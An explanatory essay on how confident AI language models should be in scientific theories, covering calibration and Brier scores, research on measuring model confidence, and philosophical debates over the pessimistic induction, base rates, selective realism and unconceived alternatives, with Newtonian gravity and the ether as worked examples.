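# How Confident AI Systems Should Be in Today's Best Scientific Theories

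## What does it mean to be confident in a scientific theory?

A scientific theory is a connected set of general claims that explains a range of phenomena and predicts new ones. General relativity, evolution by natural selection and the germ theory of disease are all examples. Each goes far beyond any single measurement, and many theories involve things that nobody can see directly. Confidence in a whole theory, as opposed to a single fact or reading, is hard to define, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is warranted, partly because scientists have given up many theories that once looked about as secure as today's.

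Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and automated research agents, have made this a practical question. They learn mostly from text written by people. The scientific part of that text heavily favors currently accepted theories, so models pick up those theories along with much of the confidence with which textbooks present them. Whether that confidence is justified depends on exactly which claims it applies to, and everyday speech often leaves this unclear. For example, a physicist can say that Newton was right about gravity and also that he was wrong, and mean something true each time.

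### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The physicist Richard Feynman once told a layman that he couldn't prove flying saucers impossible, only very unlikely, and the man called this unscientific. Feynman thought that judging "what is more likely and what less likely" was just what science does. The philosopher John Norton retells the exchange in *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter on how far anyone can trust scientific theories. Norton holds that evidence can make a theory's failure very improbable but never impossible.

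Anyone can assign credences, so they need to be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. Of the claims that someone puts at 80%, about 80% should be true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. Someone who says 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their credences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Norton gives an example of calibration near certainty. A 20-year-old American can expect, on average, another 20,319 days of life. If that person infers every morning that today is not their last day, the inference will on average be right 20,318 times and wrong once. A credence of about 0.99995 fits that record, so the one failure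 doesn't show that the credence was too high.

The most common score for credences, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting (Brier 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives four claims credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the third turns out false. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, and their average is 0.175. Answering 0.5 to every claim would have scored 0.25. Answering 1 to every claim would also have scored 0.25, because the squared gap on the false claim would have been 1.

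The Brier score rewards honest credences. If claims of a certain kind prove true with frequency p, and the forecaster states q for each of them, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A forecaster can score perfectly on this measure without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Saying 0.75 for all four claims above gives an expected calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.1875, which is worse than the score of the forecaster who gave two of the true claims more confidence than the false one.

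### Four things "the theory is right" can mean

We can score a credence in a claim only if the claim is definite, and "Newtonian gravity is right" could mean at least four things: that the theory is exactly true, that it is approximately true, that the things it posits exist, or that its predictions hold within a stated domain and accuracy. The differences are clear if we consider the theory as an astronomer knew it in 1900.

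In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other with a force that decreases with the square of the distance between them. The theory had a major success in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune using a position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from it. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, describe how Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose orbit he could not fully explain with the theory. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, advances 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained. As with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Several observers reported planets inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody confirmed one.

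In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), the American astronomer Asaph Hall reviewed the other candidate explanations for Mercury's extra motion, including a slightly misshapen Sun, and concluded that "no explanation of this motion remains". He then tried changing Newton's law of gravity. If the force varies as the distance to the power n, a nearly circular orbit swings from its closest point to its farthest through an angle of 180°/√(3 + n). With Newton's value, n = −2, the angle is exactly 180° and the perihelion does not move. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so a shift of 43 arcseconds a century is roughly a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 8 parts in 100 million of a full turn. Setting n to −2.00000016 produces this shift.

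For Newton's theory of gravity to be exactly true, the inverse-square law has to hold perfectly at every distance and speed, and so does the rest of the theory, including gravity that acts without delay and time that runs the same for everybody. With the known masses, the theory's prediction for Mercury was wrong. Only unseen matter could have explained the error, and searches for it kept failing. The evidence also gave little support to an exponent of exactly 2. By the mid-1890s astronomers had checked the inverse-square law to about one part in 5,000 between the Earth's radius and the distance of the Sun. Hall's law, with an exponent slightly above 2, differs from Newton's by less than two parts in a million over that range, so it passes the same check, as do countless other laws. An astronomer in 1900 could fairly have replied that there was a reason to favor exactly 2, since a force that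 spreads over the surface of a growing sphere would weaken with the square of the distance. But the exponent is only one of many claims that must all hold for the theory to be exactly true. A credence near zero was therefore defensible in 1900, though not required. After Einstein derived Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity in 1915, a higher credence was hard to defend.

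**Approximate truth.** A theory is approximately true if it is close enough to the truth in stated respects, but those respects can be hard to state. In *Small-r realism* Norton gives the example of the Washington Monument, which is a little under 555 feet tall. It is clear what "approximately 560 feet tall" means. It is less clear what it means to say it is approximately true that the monument, a granite column in the Mall, is 560 feet tall, because the approximation could be in the height, the place, the shape or the stone. A cautious nineteenth-century Newtonian who called the theory approximately true was making a similarly unclear claim, and had no way of knowing that the simple rule for adding velocities breaks down near the speed of light. Norton takes this to be decisive against the whole notion of approximate truth, which seems too strong. If the Newtonian had said "the forces come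 out nearly right for slow bodies in weak gravity", the claim would have been clear, deserved a high credence, and held up. The objection works against people who don't state the respects, as is often the case.

Confidence in a theory can mean confidence that the things it posits exist. Newton's theory posits masses and a force that acts across empty space. General relativity keeps masses but replaces the force with the geometry of spacetime, which determines the paths planets follow. Each posit therefore needs its own credence, and in 1900 the force deserved a much lower one than the masses did. Successful prediction is an inconsistent guide to whether a posit exists. Astronomers inferred an unseen body from the odd motion of Uranus and found Neptune, but the same inference from Mercury's motion led them to propose Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

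Being confident in a theory can also mean being confident that its predictions are accurate within stated limits. An astronomer in 1900 could have claimed only that the inverse-square law gives the attraction to within one part in 5,000 at distances between the Earth's radius and the distance of the Sun. That claim deserved near-certainty then and still does. A loose enough claim holds even for Mercury, because Newton's theory predicts the drift of its perihelion to within 50 arcseconds a century. General relativity explains why these claims hold.

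| Meaning of "Newtonian gravity is right" | Defensible credence in 1900 | Verdict today |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly true | Below 0.05 | False |
| Approximately true, for slow bodies in weak gravity | Above 0.95 | True |
| Its force acting across space exists | Middling | No such force in general relativity |
| Accurate to 1 part in 5,000, from the Earth's radius to the Sun's distance | Above 0.99 | True |

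The credences in the table are rough judgements, and another reader could reach different numbers from the same evidence. Their order is harder to dispute, because exact truth entails the other three claims and no claim can be more probable than something it entails.

### Believing a theory and accepting it

Scientific realism is the view that successful, mature theories are at least approximately true, including what they claim about unobservable things. In this debate, "observable" means perceptible with the unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. Some realists define their view by the approximate truth of theories, and others by the existence of the things theories posit. Few realists claim that theories are exactly true, and many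 think that even the best current theories are probably false, strictly speaking.

Lyons (2025) says in *Scientific Realism* that the core question is whether people can justifiably believe that science accurately describes a reality beyond what humans can experience. Antirealists doubt this in several ways. Instrumentalists, for example, treat talk of unobservable things as a tool for predicting observable ones. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 72% favoured realism and 15% antirealism.

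Bas van Fraassen, the most influential antirealist of recent decades, distinguished believing a theory, which means holding that it is true, from accepting it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) explains, someone who accepts a theory commits to working within it but need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Van Fraassen's "scientific agnostic" accepts current science in this way and believes it neither true nor false. His doctrine is about the aim of science, so individual scientists are still free to believe that their theories are true.

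Accepting a theory in this sense is still a strong commitment, because empirical adequacy covers every observable event, past and future, whether or not anyone measures it. Newtonian gravity arguably fell short of that standard by 1900, since Mercury is visible to the naked eye and its path disagreed with the calculations. A claim that the theory holds within a stated domain and accuracy is weaker than a claim of empirical adequacy, so it could stay nearly certain despite the theory's difficulty with Mercury.

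As van Fraassen describes them, scientists who merely accept a theory still explain things with it and answer questions as though it were true, so their ordinary talk doesn't reveal whether they believe it. Similarly, a language model could give fluent answers about curved spacetime with almost any credence in general relativity, so finding its credence takes a separate measurement.

### How a language model's confidence can be read

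A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. In the first stage of training, the model takes in some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions over a large share of the text available on the internet and in books, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers to instructions and on rewards, which may come from people who rate its answers or from automatic checks.

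A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends. Results published after that date have no effect on the numbers inside the model, although a model with a search tool can look them up. If scientists overturned a theory the month after the cutoff, a model without a search tool would still treat it as secure.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three ways to read a model's confidence. The first is internal and multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer, usually with a correction for length. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the length-corrected figure is its square root, 0.6. The second is to ask the model for a number, such as "80% sure". The third is to look at its behaviour, including hedging words like "probably" and refusals to answer. These readings often disagree, and each has a weakness.

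A model's internal probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer, even though they look like the most direct evidence of its confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. The average internal confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether internal probabilities or stated numbers were better calibrated.

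Most users will see the confidence number a model states, which is generated text like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model the wording people use when they feel sure, but not the accuracy that usually goes with that wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on a hard ten-choice test stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities. Those models were weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for the leading ones. But the result does show that a model's stated confidence can be far from its internal probabilities on the same question.

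Hedging words might still be useful if each model used them consistently, even if a model's "perhaps" meant 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's underlying confidence by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how rarely they contradicted the original, then averaged that figure over the sentences containing each hedge. The averages carried over fairly well to new questions within one kind of task but not to other tasks, where GPT-5's typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The hedges stayed in roughly the same order of confidence from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging at all.

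The later stages of training appear to make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but become less so in later stages, even as their accuracy improves. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) also reports that calibration can degrade after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards. Developers seldom publish the figures that would show how much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no measurement of calibration.

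### Why theories are harder to score than facts

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* describes a way to check a model's confidence on questions of fact by asking for its chance of answering a question correctly, having it answer many times, and comparing the stated chance with the share of correct answers. This requires an answer key from outside the model. Trivia, arithmetic and code have answer keys and thousands of questions to average over, but there are few major scientific theories. Newtonian gravity is not exactly true, so an astronomer who gave its exact truth a probability of 0.99 would have a worse Brier score on that claim (0.98) than one who gave it 0.6 (0.36), but a single case isn't enough to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck.

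Breaking a theory into many smaller claims is of limited help in testing calibration, because the claims are true or false together. Take ten claims with a credence of 0.9 each. If they are independent, about one should fail, and five failures would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If all ten depend on the same theory, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected Brier score is 0.09 in both cases, but in the second the actual score is always 0.01 or 0.81, so the ten claims are only as informative as one. The same can happen with whole theories that share a mechanics or a picture of matter.

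Verdicts on scientific theories can also take centuries. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, Le Verrier announced the excess motion of Mercury in 1859, and nobody explained it with a better theory until 1915. Evidence can show that a theory is not exactly true, but no amount of evidence can make a theory certain, so a theory that survives is never finally scored as true. It stays unscored, and may be scored as false a century later. Claims with a stated domain and accuracy are much easier to settle, but they are also the claims that realists and antirealists disagree about least. For more ambitious claims, nearly all the available verdicts are on theories that scientists have already replaced.

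## Do past failures show that today's theories will fail too?

Most older theories have been judged wrong. The argument that today's theories will probably fare no better is called the pessimistic induction, though people made it long before it had that name. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that, unless his own century was an exception, some of its science would look to later generations much as medieval scholasticism looked to his. Two years later the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the dispute ended soon after 1900, when work by Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin persuaded leading sceptics that atoms exist. Philosophers revived the argument in the 1970s.

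### Successful theories that turned out to be false

The best-known evidence for the argument is a list in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) of a dozen theories that once worked well but whose central posits scientists no longer believe in. One of these posits was phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. Another was caloric, a fluid thought to flow from hot bodies to cold ones, which Antoine Lavoisier, Pierre-Simon Laplace and others used to explain how heat conducts, radiates and takes part in chemical reactions. A third was the ether, a medium that physicists thought filled all of space and vibrated to produce light.

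The ether is the hardest of these cases for realists. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which relied on the ether, had the startling implication that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its center, and experimenters found the spot. Laudan also cites James Clerk Maxwell, the founder of electromagnetic theory, as saying that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

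Other items on the list are weaker. Laudan set a loose standard for success, counting any theory that had explained a variety of things and made some correct predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone would put the evidence for the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, or for the four humors of ancient medicine, on a par with the evidence for current theories. Later lists by the philosophers Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers keep phlogiston, caloric and the ether and add cases that are harder to dismiss. One is Niels Bohr's correct prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium, which he derived from a model of the atom that physicists have since replaced.

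Philosophers have drawn two different arguments from such lists. One is that the lists seem to refute the realist inference from success to truth. Realists had said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least close to the truth. But several theories on the lists predicted well even though their central posits don't exist, and such theories can hardly be close to the truth. This refutation implies nothing about whether any current theory will fail. The other argument is that most successful theories of the past were false, so most successful theories of today are probably false too. Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* distinguishes the two arguments and notes that some readers think Laudan intended only the refutation.

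The forecast is awkward because it relies on today's theories to show that the old ones were false, and then concludes that today's theories are probably false as well. Its defenders get around this by assuming, for the sake of argument, their opponents' premise that most current theories are true. Most past theories were then false, since they conflict with the current ones. By induction, most current theories are false too, which contradicts the premise.

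A few striking cases are not enough for either argument. One counterexample would defeat the claim that every successful theory is approximately true, but realists seldom claim that much. They can hold that successful theories are usually approximately true, just as birds usually fly even though kiwis don't. Exceptions count against this weaker claim only if they are common, and forecasting whether today's theories will fail requires an estimate of how common they are. Laudan guessed, without giving a count, that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something real, one could find "half a dozen" whose terms do not.

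### The base-rate objection

In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis objected that success can be an excellent sign of truth even if there is a long list of successful false theories. Suppose scientists proposed 1,000 theories, of which 100 were true, and that 90% of the true theories succeeded but only 5% of the false ones did. Then 90 true theories and 45 false ones succeeded. A historian could list nearly four times as many successful false theories as Laudan did, even though two thirds of the successful theories (90 out of 135) would have been true.

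Laudan's ratio of six to one is much worse than this, but it could arise simply because few theories are true. If only 9 theories in 1,000 were true, and the success rates stayed the same, about 8 true theories and about 50 false ones would succeed.

| True theories among 1,000 proposed | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
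| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

In every row, success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 18, the ratio of 90% to 5%. The rows differ only in the base rate, the share of true theories among all those proposed. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare this to a medical test that catches every case of a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and 50 of those will be healthy. Most of the positive results are false because the disease is rare, not because the test is bad.

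The objection seriously weakens the refutation, since a high ratio of false successes to true ones no longer shows that success is a poor guide to truth. It weakens the forecast much less. Someone deciding how far to believe a current theory needs the last column of the table, and a pessimist can say that science today is still in the top row. To reply, a realist has to argue that true theories make up a larger share of the candidates now than they used to, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that without already knowing which theories are true. Magnus and Callender make the same point against the realists' own argument that success would be a miracle if theories were not true, since that argument also depends on a base rate that nobody knows.

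A pessimist can also question the 5%. If 30% of false theories had succeeded, there would have been 270 successful false theories and 90 successful true ones, so only a quarter of the successful theories would have been true. Historians could settle this in principle, but only if they counted the unsuccessful theories too. Lewis thought nobody had attempted such a survey because it would be so difficult. Magnus and Callender doubt that a neutral count is possible, because it is unclear, for example, how many different theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been.

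These calculations treat a theory as if it were drawn at random from a pool. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, denies that the realist's argument can be read that way, so she thinks the base-rate charge against it fails. She has a point, because anyone who asks about the germ theory of disease knows more about it than that it is one successful theory among many. Magnus and Callender themselves recommend giving up wholesale arguments about science and looking at the evidence for particular things, such as Perrin's experiments on atoms. That is sound advice, but believers in the ether also had particular evidence, some of it very good, so it is still worth asking how often people with evidence of that quality have been wrong.

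### Which past theories are a fair sample?

Any forecast from a track record depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. Laudan's examples are old, and Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argues that this makes them unrepresentative. At least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and Fahrbach claims that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable in that period, including the atomic theory of matter, evolution, and the role of viruses and bacteria in infectious disease. By his reckoning, the failures that pessimists cite come from the first 5% of scientific work. The track record therefore looks good when past science is measured by the amount of work instead of the number of years.

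Fahrbach's premise about growth has held up. *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024) reports that the number of published papers has doubled about every 10 to 15 years since 1900, and grown by 8% to 9% a year since 1980. But the number of papers only indirectly measures how severely scientists have tested their best theories. Another critic, Florian Müller, expects diminishing returns, because basic results usually take much less work to establish than advances in a mature field.

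K. Brad Wray replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years always contain seven eighths of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could have said that most scientific work had been done since 1830, and that science's best theories had been stable since then. Those theories would have included the ether, since Laudan dates the first successful wave theory of light to the 1820s. Because the argument would have been wrong in 1890, Wray sees no reason to trust it today.

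Wray's reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that science was as far from the truth in 1890, or in antiquity, as it is today. If theories have been improving, an argument that was bad in 1890 can be better now. Fahrbach (2016), in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, defends this asymmetry by arguing that each of today's best theories has far more predictive success than any refuted theory ever had. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, describes such arguments as tacitly privileging the present. But privileging the present can be justified, and historians could check Fahrbach's claim by counting how many precise and varied predictions each refuted theory got right before it failed.

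*The probabilistic no miracles argument* treats stability as a separate piece of evidence for realism. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much a few decades of stability should count. The philosopher William Newton-Smith suggested that any theory will turn out false within about 200 years. Suppose, more mildly, that half of all major theories fail within 200 years, at a steady rate. A given theory then has a 77% chance of lasting 75 years, so one theory's survival since 1950 is only weak evidence against that rate. Ten independent theories have about a 7% chance of all lasting that long, so if they all did, that would be fairly strong evidence against the assumed failure rate.

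Two things weaken that evidence. The ten theories may share assumptions and so succeed or fail together. They also have to be chosen from the theories scientists accepted in 1950, because a list of today's best theories leaves out any that have failed since. One important belief that failed was that continents do not move sideways. Laudan points out that most geologists held it from about 1920 to 1960, when geology was a successful science. Fahrbach allows that the predecessors of plate tectonics were "arguably successful". He would presumably say that they were much less successful than the atomic theory, for example. That may be right, but then the argument covers only a small group of very well-tested theories.

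Random sampling is a more direct way to get a fair sample. In 2013 Moti Mizrahi collected 124 things that various sources called a "theory", picked 40 at random, and found that scientists still accepted about 72%, had abandoned 15%, and were still debating the rest. He concluded that the record favors an optimistic induction, if it favors any. But his sources weren't neutral. Ruhmkorff notes that three of the four were not mainly historical. One was the *Oxford Dictionary of Biology*, and a dictionary of current biology is unlikely to list theories that biologists gave up long ago. Scientists may also later abandon theories they accept now. A sample taken in 1850 would have counted the ether theory as accepted.

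### Whether better methods break the pattern

Even a fair sample of past theories tells us about today's only if today's scientists are like past ones in the ways that matter. In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush starts by granting pessimists that people ought to be calibrated, so anyone who learns that they are less reliable than they thought should lower their confidence to match. If someone says there is a 30% chance of rain, and it has rained on 60% of the days when they said this before, 60% is the better number for today. In the same way, if scientists' theories of some kind prove true 80% of the time, a credence of 0.99 in the next one is too high, however good the evidence looks to the scientists themselves. A fact about scientists in general can therefore bear on a belief about quantum theory, for instance, even if nobody has found fault with the experiments behind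 it.

Roush denies that our predecessors' record measures our own reliability. A track record is one way to estimate reliability, but an engineer can also judge a machine by how it works. Scientists now have control groups, random assignment, a large body of statistics, and computers that can search huge numbers of possibilities. These tools catch errors that older methods missed. Roush borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a man who falls from a tall building and says, as he passes the 40th floor, "So far, so good." His induction fails because he knows other things about falling. Roush argues that knowing that methods have changed should similarly interrupt the pessimist's induction.

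One objection is that earlier scientists also had better methods than their predecessors and still ended up with false theories. Roush answers that, if so, the induction didn't apply to them either. This seems too quick, because many successive generations improved their methods and still accepted some false fundamental theories, and a new statistical technique doesn't obviously interrupt that pattern. Roush also puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, who has to show that today's methods are no more reliable than the old ones. That may be fair in a debate, but someone who has to state a credence needs an estimate of how much the new methods improve reliability, not just evidence that they differ from the old ones.

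Her argument works better when applied to one theory at a time, as she ends up recommending. It then depends on whether methods changed in a relevant way between a given theory and the one it replaced. She thinks they did for special relativity. Earlier physicists had mostly assumed that the speed of light varies with the observer's motion, whereas Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, and then others with increasing rigor, tested whether it does. Roush is less hopeful about the most general theories than her title suggests. She thinks science has so far done little to earn confidence in their truth, but she bases this on the evidence and not on the historical record.

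### From all of science to one field

Ruhmkorff also thinks that the induction fails when it covers all of science, partly because theories are not independent of one another. Rival theories of the same thing exclude one another, so the failure of one can make the next more likely. If Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder.

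Eliminating rivals helps the optimist only if the true theory is probably among the candidates. Ruhmkorff imagines an urn of 100 balls, one red (the true theory) and 99 white (false theories), with a 10% chance that the red ball fell out before the drawing began. After 50 white balls have been drawn, the chance that the red one is missing has risen to 18%. After 90 it is 53%, and after 99 it is 92%. So eliminating rivals at first supports the remaining theory only modestly less than one would like, but by the end it hardly supports it at all. Ruhmkorff thinks real science is too unlike the urn for the pessimist to rely on this example, since scientists do not start with a complete list of candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases a separate argument on the theories missing from the list.

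Ruhmkorff also objects that the global induction undermines itself, because it uses induction, one of the methods of science, to conclude that the methods of science are unreliable. An induction about a single field or method avoids this problem, because researchers can check that field or method using other methods.

His example comes from medicine. In 2005 John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited clinical studies published between 1990 and 2003. Larger or better-designed studies later contradicted 16% of them, and found for another 16% that the effect was less than half as large as first reported. Nobody had retested 24%, so 41% of the retested studies failed in one of these two ways. For example, a 1991 study suggested that hormone therapy greatly reduces women's risk of coronary disease, but more powerful studies in 1998 and 2002 found that it makes coronary outcomes worse.

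Those figures are two decades old, so they are not a reliable estimate of how often medical research fails today. They are still an example of a usable track record, because each case is a published study that can be counted, and the cases come from a short period with fairly constant methods. Ioannidis also looked for the causes of failure, which helps in deciding where else to expect it. Later work contradicted five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, and the studies that failed had a median of 624 subjects, against 2,165 for those that held up. In 2005, a reader of a new, highly cited result from a single study could reasonably have given it about a 0.6 chance of surviving a better test, and a lower chance if the study was small and not randomized.

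Ioannidis's scoring is flawed, partly because it can depend on the order in which studies appear. If one study found that a drug cuts cholesterol by 65% and a later one found 10%, the earlier study would count as refuted, but if they had appeared in the opposite order, the earlier study would count as confirmed. Ruhmkorff still expects the main result to hold under a better measure.

The most important limit is that Ioannidis counted single findings. A 41% failure rate among first reports of drug effects gives no reason to doubt the germ theory of disease, which has rested on many kinds of evidence for over a century. It doesn't even apply to a drug effect that several large trials have confirmed. For theories, Ruhmkorff suggests asking historians of each field which theories scientists accepted, what methods they used to reach them, how long they held them, and when they gave them up. Researchers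 could then include theories that have not failed yet by using the statistics that medicine uses for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The results would probably differ considerably between particle physics and nutrition.

### Believing only the parts that survive

The pessimist treats each theory as either true or false as a whole. Selective realists think this is a mistake, because scientists who give up a theory usually keep some of it. Their favorite example is the same one that seemed to count most against realism.

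In the 1820s Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane in which the rays travel, the amplitude of the reflected wave is sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) times that of the incoming wave, where i is the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For ordinary glass and an incoming ray at 45°, r is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30, so the surface reflects about 9% of the light's energy. Fresnel thought that the amplitude described the motion of the ether. In Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, some forty years later, the same equation holds, but the amplitude is the strength of an electric field. Physicists later dropped the ether but kept the equation, which opticians still use.

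Henri Poincaré used this case in 1900 to answer people who called science bankrupt. He said that the relations expressed by the equations survive changes of theory, and that these relations are all we can know of the world behind appearances. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as structural realism, the view that we should believe a successful theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are made of. A physicist of the 1880s who followed this advice would have believed Fresnel's equations and withheld judgment on the ether.

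Stathis Psillos and Philip Kitcher, who are also selective realists, would keep more than equations. They believe the parts of a theory that were needed to make its successful predictions. Psillos argues, for example, that the successes of the caloric theory did not depend on heat being a material substance, because weaker assumptions about heat lead to the same predictions. If he is right, those successes never supported the existence of caloric, so its rejection is not evidence against believing only the parts that were needed. This view has an advantage over structural realism, because a claim about structure alone may have very little content. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that if a theory fits what we can observe, and claims only that some set of relations with the right pattern exists, then the claim is true of almost any collection with enough members.

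Laudan had warned that this kind of retreat would weaken the realist position. Realists had generally said that a successful test supports the whole theory, including its claims about hidden causes. If tests support only some parts, the unsupported parts may be the deepest claims, which realists most wanted to believe.

Another objection, from Stanford, is that selective realists rely on hindsight. They use current theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two lists match. Psillos replies that the sources of success can be found independently, and he gives a good example. Before Einstein had a rival theory, astronomers knew that Newton's law, applied to the pull of the other planets, accounted for most of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein therefore knew that his theory had to give nearly the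 same law for weak gravity.

Mercury is an unusually clear case, though. Maxwell, the leading expert on light in his day, was wrong about the ether. He had the same equations that Worrall had a century later, but he thought the ether was among the best-supported things in physics. To be useful for forecasting, selective realism needs a test that scientists can apply before a theory fails. Vickers has proposed something close to this. For each assumption behind a successful prediction, scientists would look for the weakest claim that still yields the prediction, and believe no more than that. This test can be applied to current theories, at least in principle. But critics have offered cases that they say it gets wrong, including the nineteenth-century theory that bad air, or miasma, causes disease. Vickers himself worries that repeatedly weakening the claims would leave only mathematical structure.

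### How large the discount should be

*Understanding scientific progress* describes the historical record as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how much to trust the ordinary scientific evidence for a theory. The record can justify less confidence in a theory than the ordinary evidence alone would suggest, but it can't justify ignoring that evidence. No single reduction in confidence suits all of science, because failure rates differ between fields and between early findings and well-tested theories.

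The discount also depends on which of the four meanings of "the theory is right" is in question. It should be largest for exact truth, since even the past theories that realists are proudest of, such as Newton's, are not exactly true. The record is mixed for the existence of a theory's posits. Atoms and microbes have lasted, while phlogiston, caloric and the ether have not, so the discount should depend on how much the theory's predictions rely on the posit and how similar posits have fared. Approximate truth in stated respects deserves a smaller discount. Accuracy within a tested domain needs very little discount when many independent measurements support it, but can need a large one when the evidence is a single new clinical result.

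A physicist in 1880 could have given separate credences to four claims about the wave theory of light: that the ether exists, that the theory is exactly true, that light spreads and interferes like a wave in the respects physicists had tested, and that Fresnel's equations are accurate. The first two are false, and the last two are true. A physicist who gave all four a credence of 0.99 would have had a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as someone who answered 0.5 to everything. Another, who gave 0.99 to the tested wave behavior and the equations but 0.6 to the ether and 0.1 to exact truth, would have scored 0.09. Such numbers are easy to choose in hindsight, but the second physicist would have had some grounds for them in 1880, because scientists had already given up phlogiston and caloric, two other invisible substances that had once seemed to explain a great deal.

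## How much room should be left for theories nobody has thought of?

The physicist of 1880 who gave the ether a credence of 0.6 left 0.4 for the chance that it didn't exist, but could not have named a good theory of light that didn't involve it. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists studying the most fundamental questions are usually in this position. The evidence may support another theory just as well, but they can't weigh it against the accepted one because nobody has thought of it.

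### Choosing a theory by elimination

Scientists often choose a theory by listing the candidates and ruling out all but one. Stanford calls this eliminative inference, and it is reliable only if the list includes every serious candidate. The physicist Pierre Duhem recognized this problem in 1906. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, cite his example of the choice between light as particles and light as waves. Duhem asked whether light could be something else altogether, which is how quantum theory later described it.

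Elimination works well enough in daily life, where people can usually list the likely causes of a puddle on the kitchen floor. But *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about computers and can't work out by elimination why theirs has stopped, because the real cause probably won't be on their list. Stanford thinks scientists are in much the same position when they study things far from ordinary experience, such as the nature of light or the origin of life.

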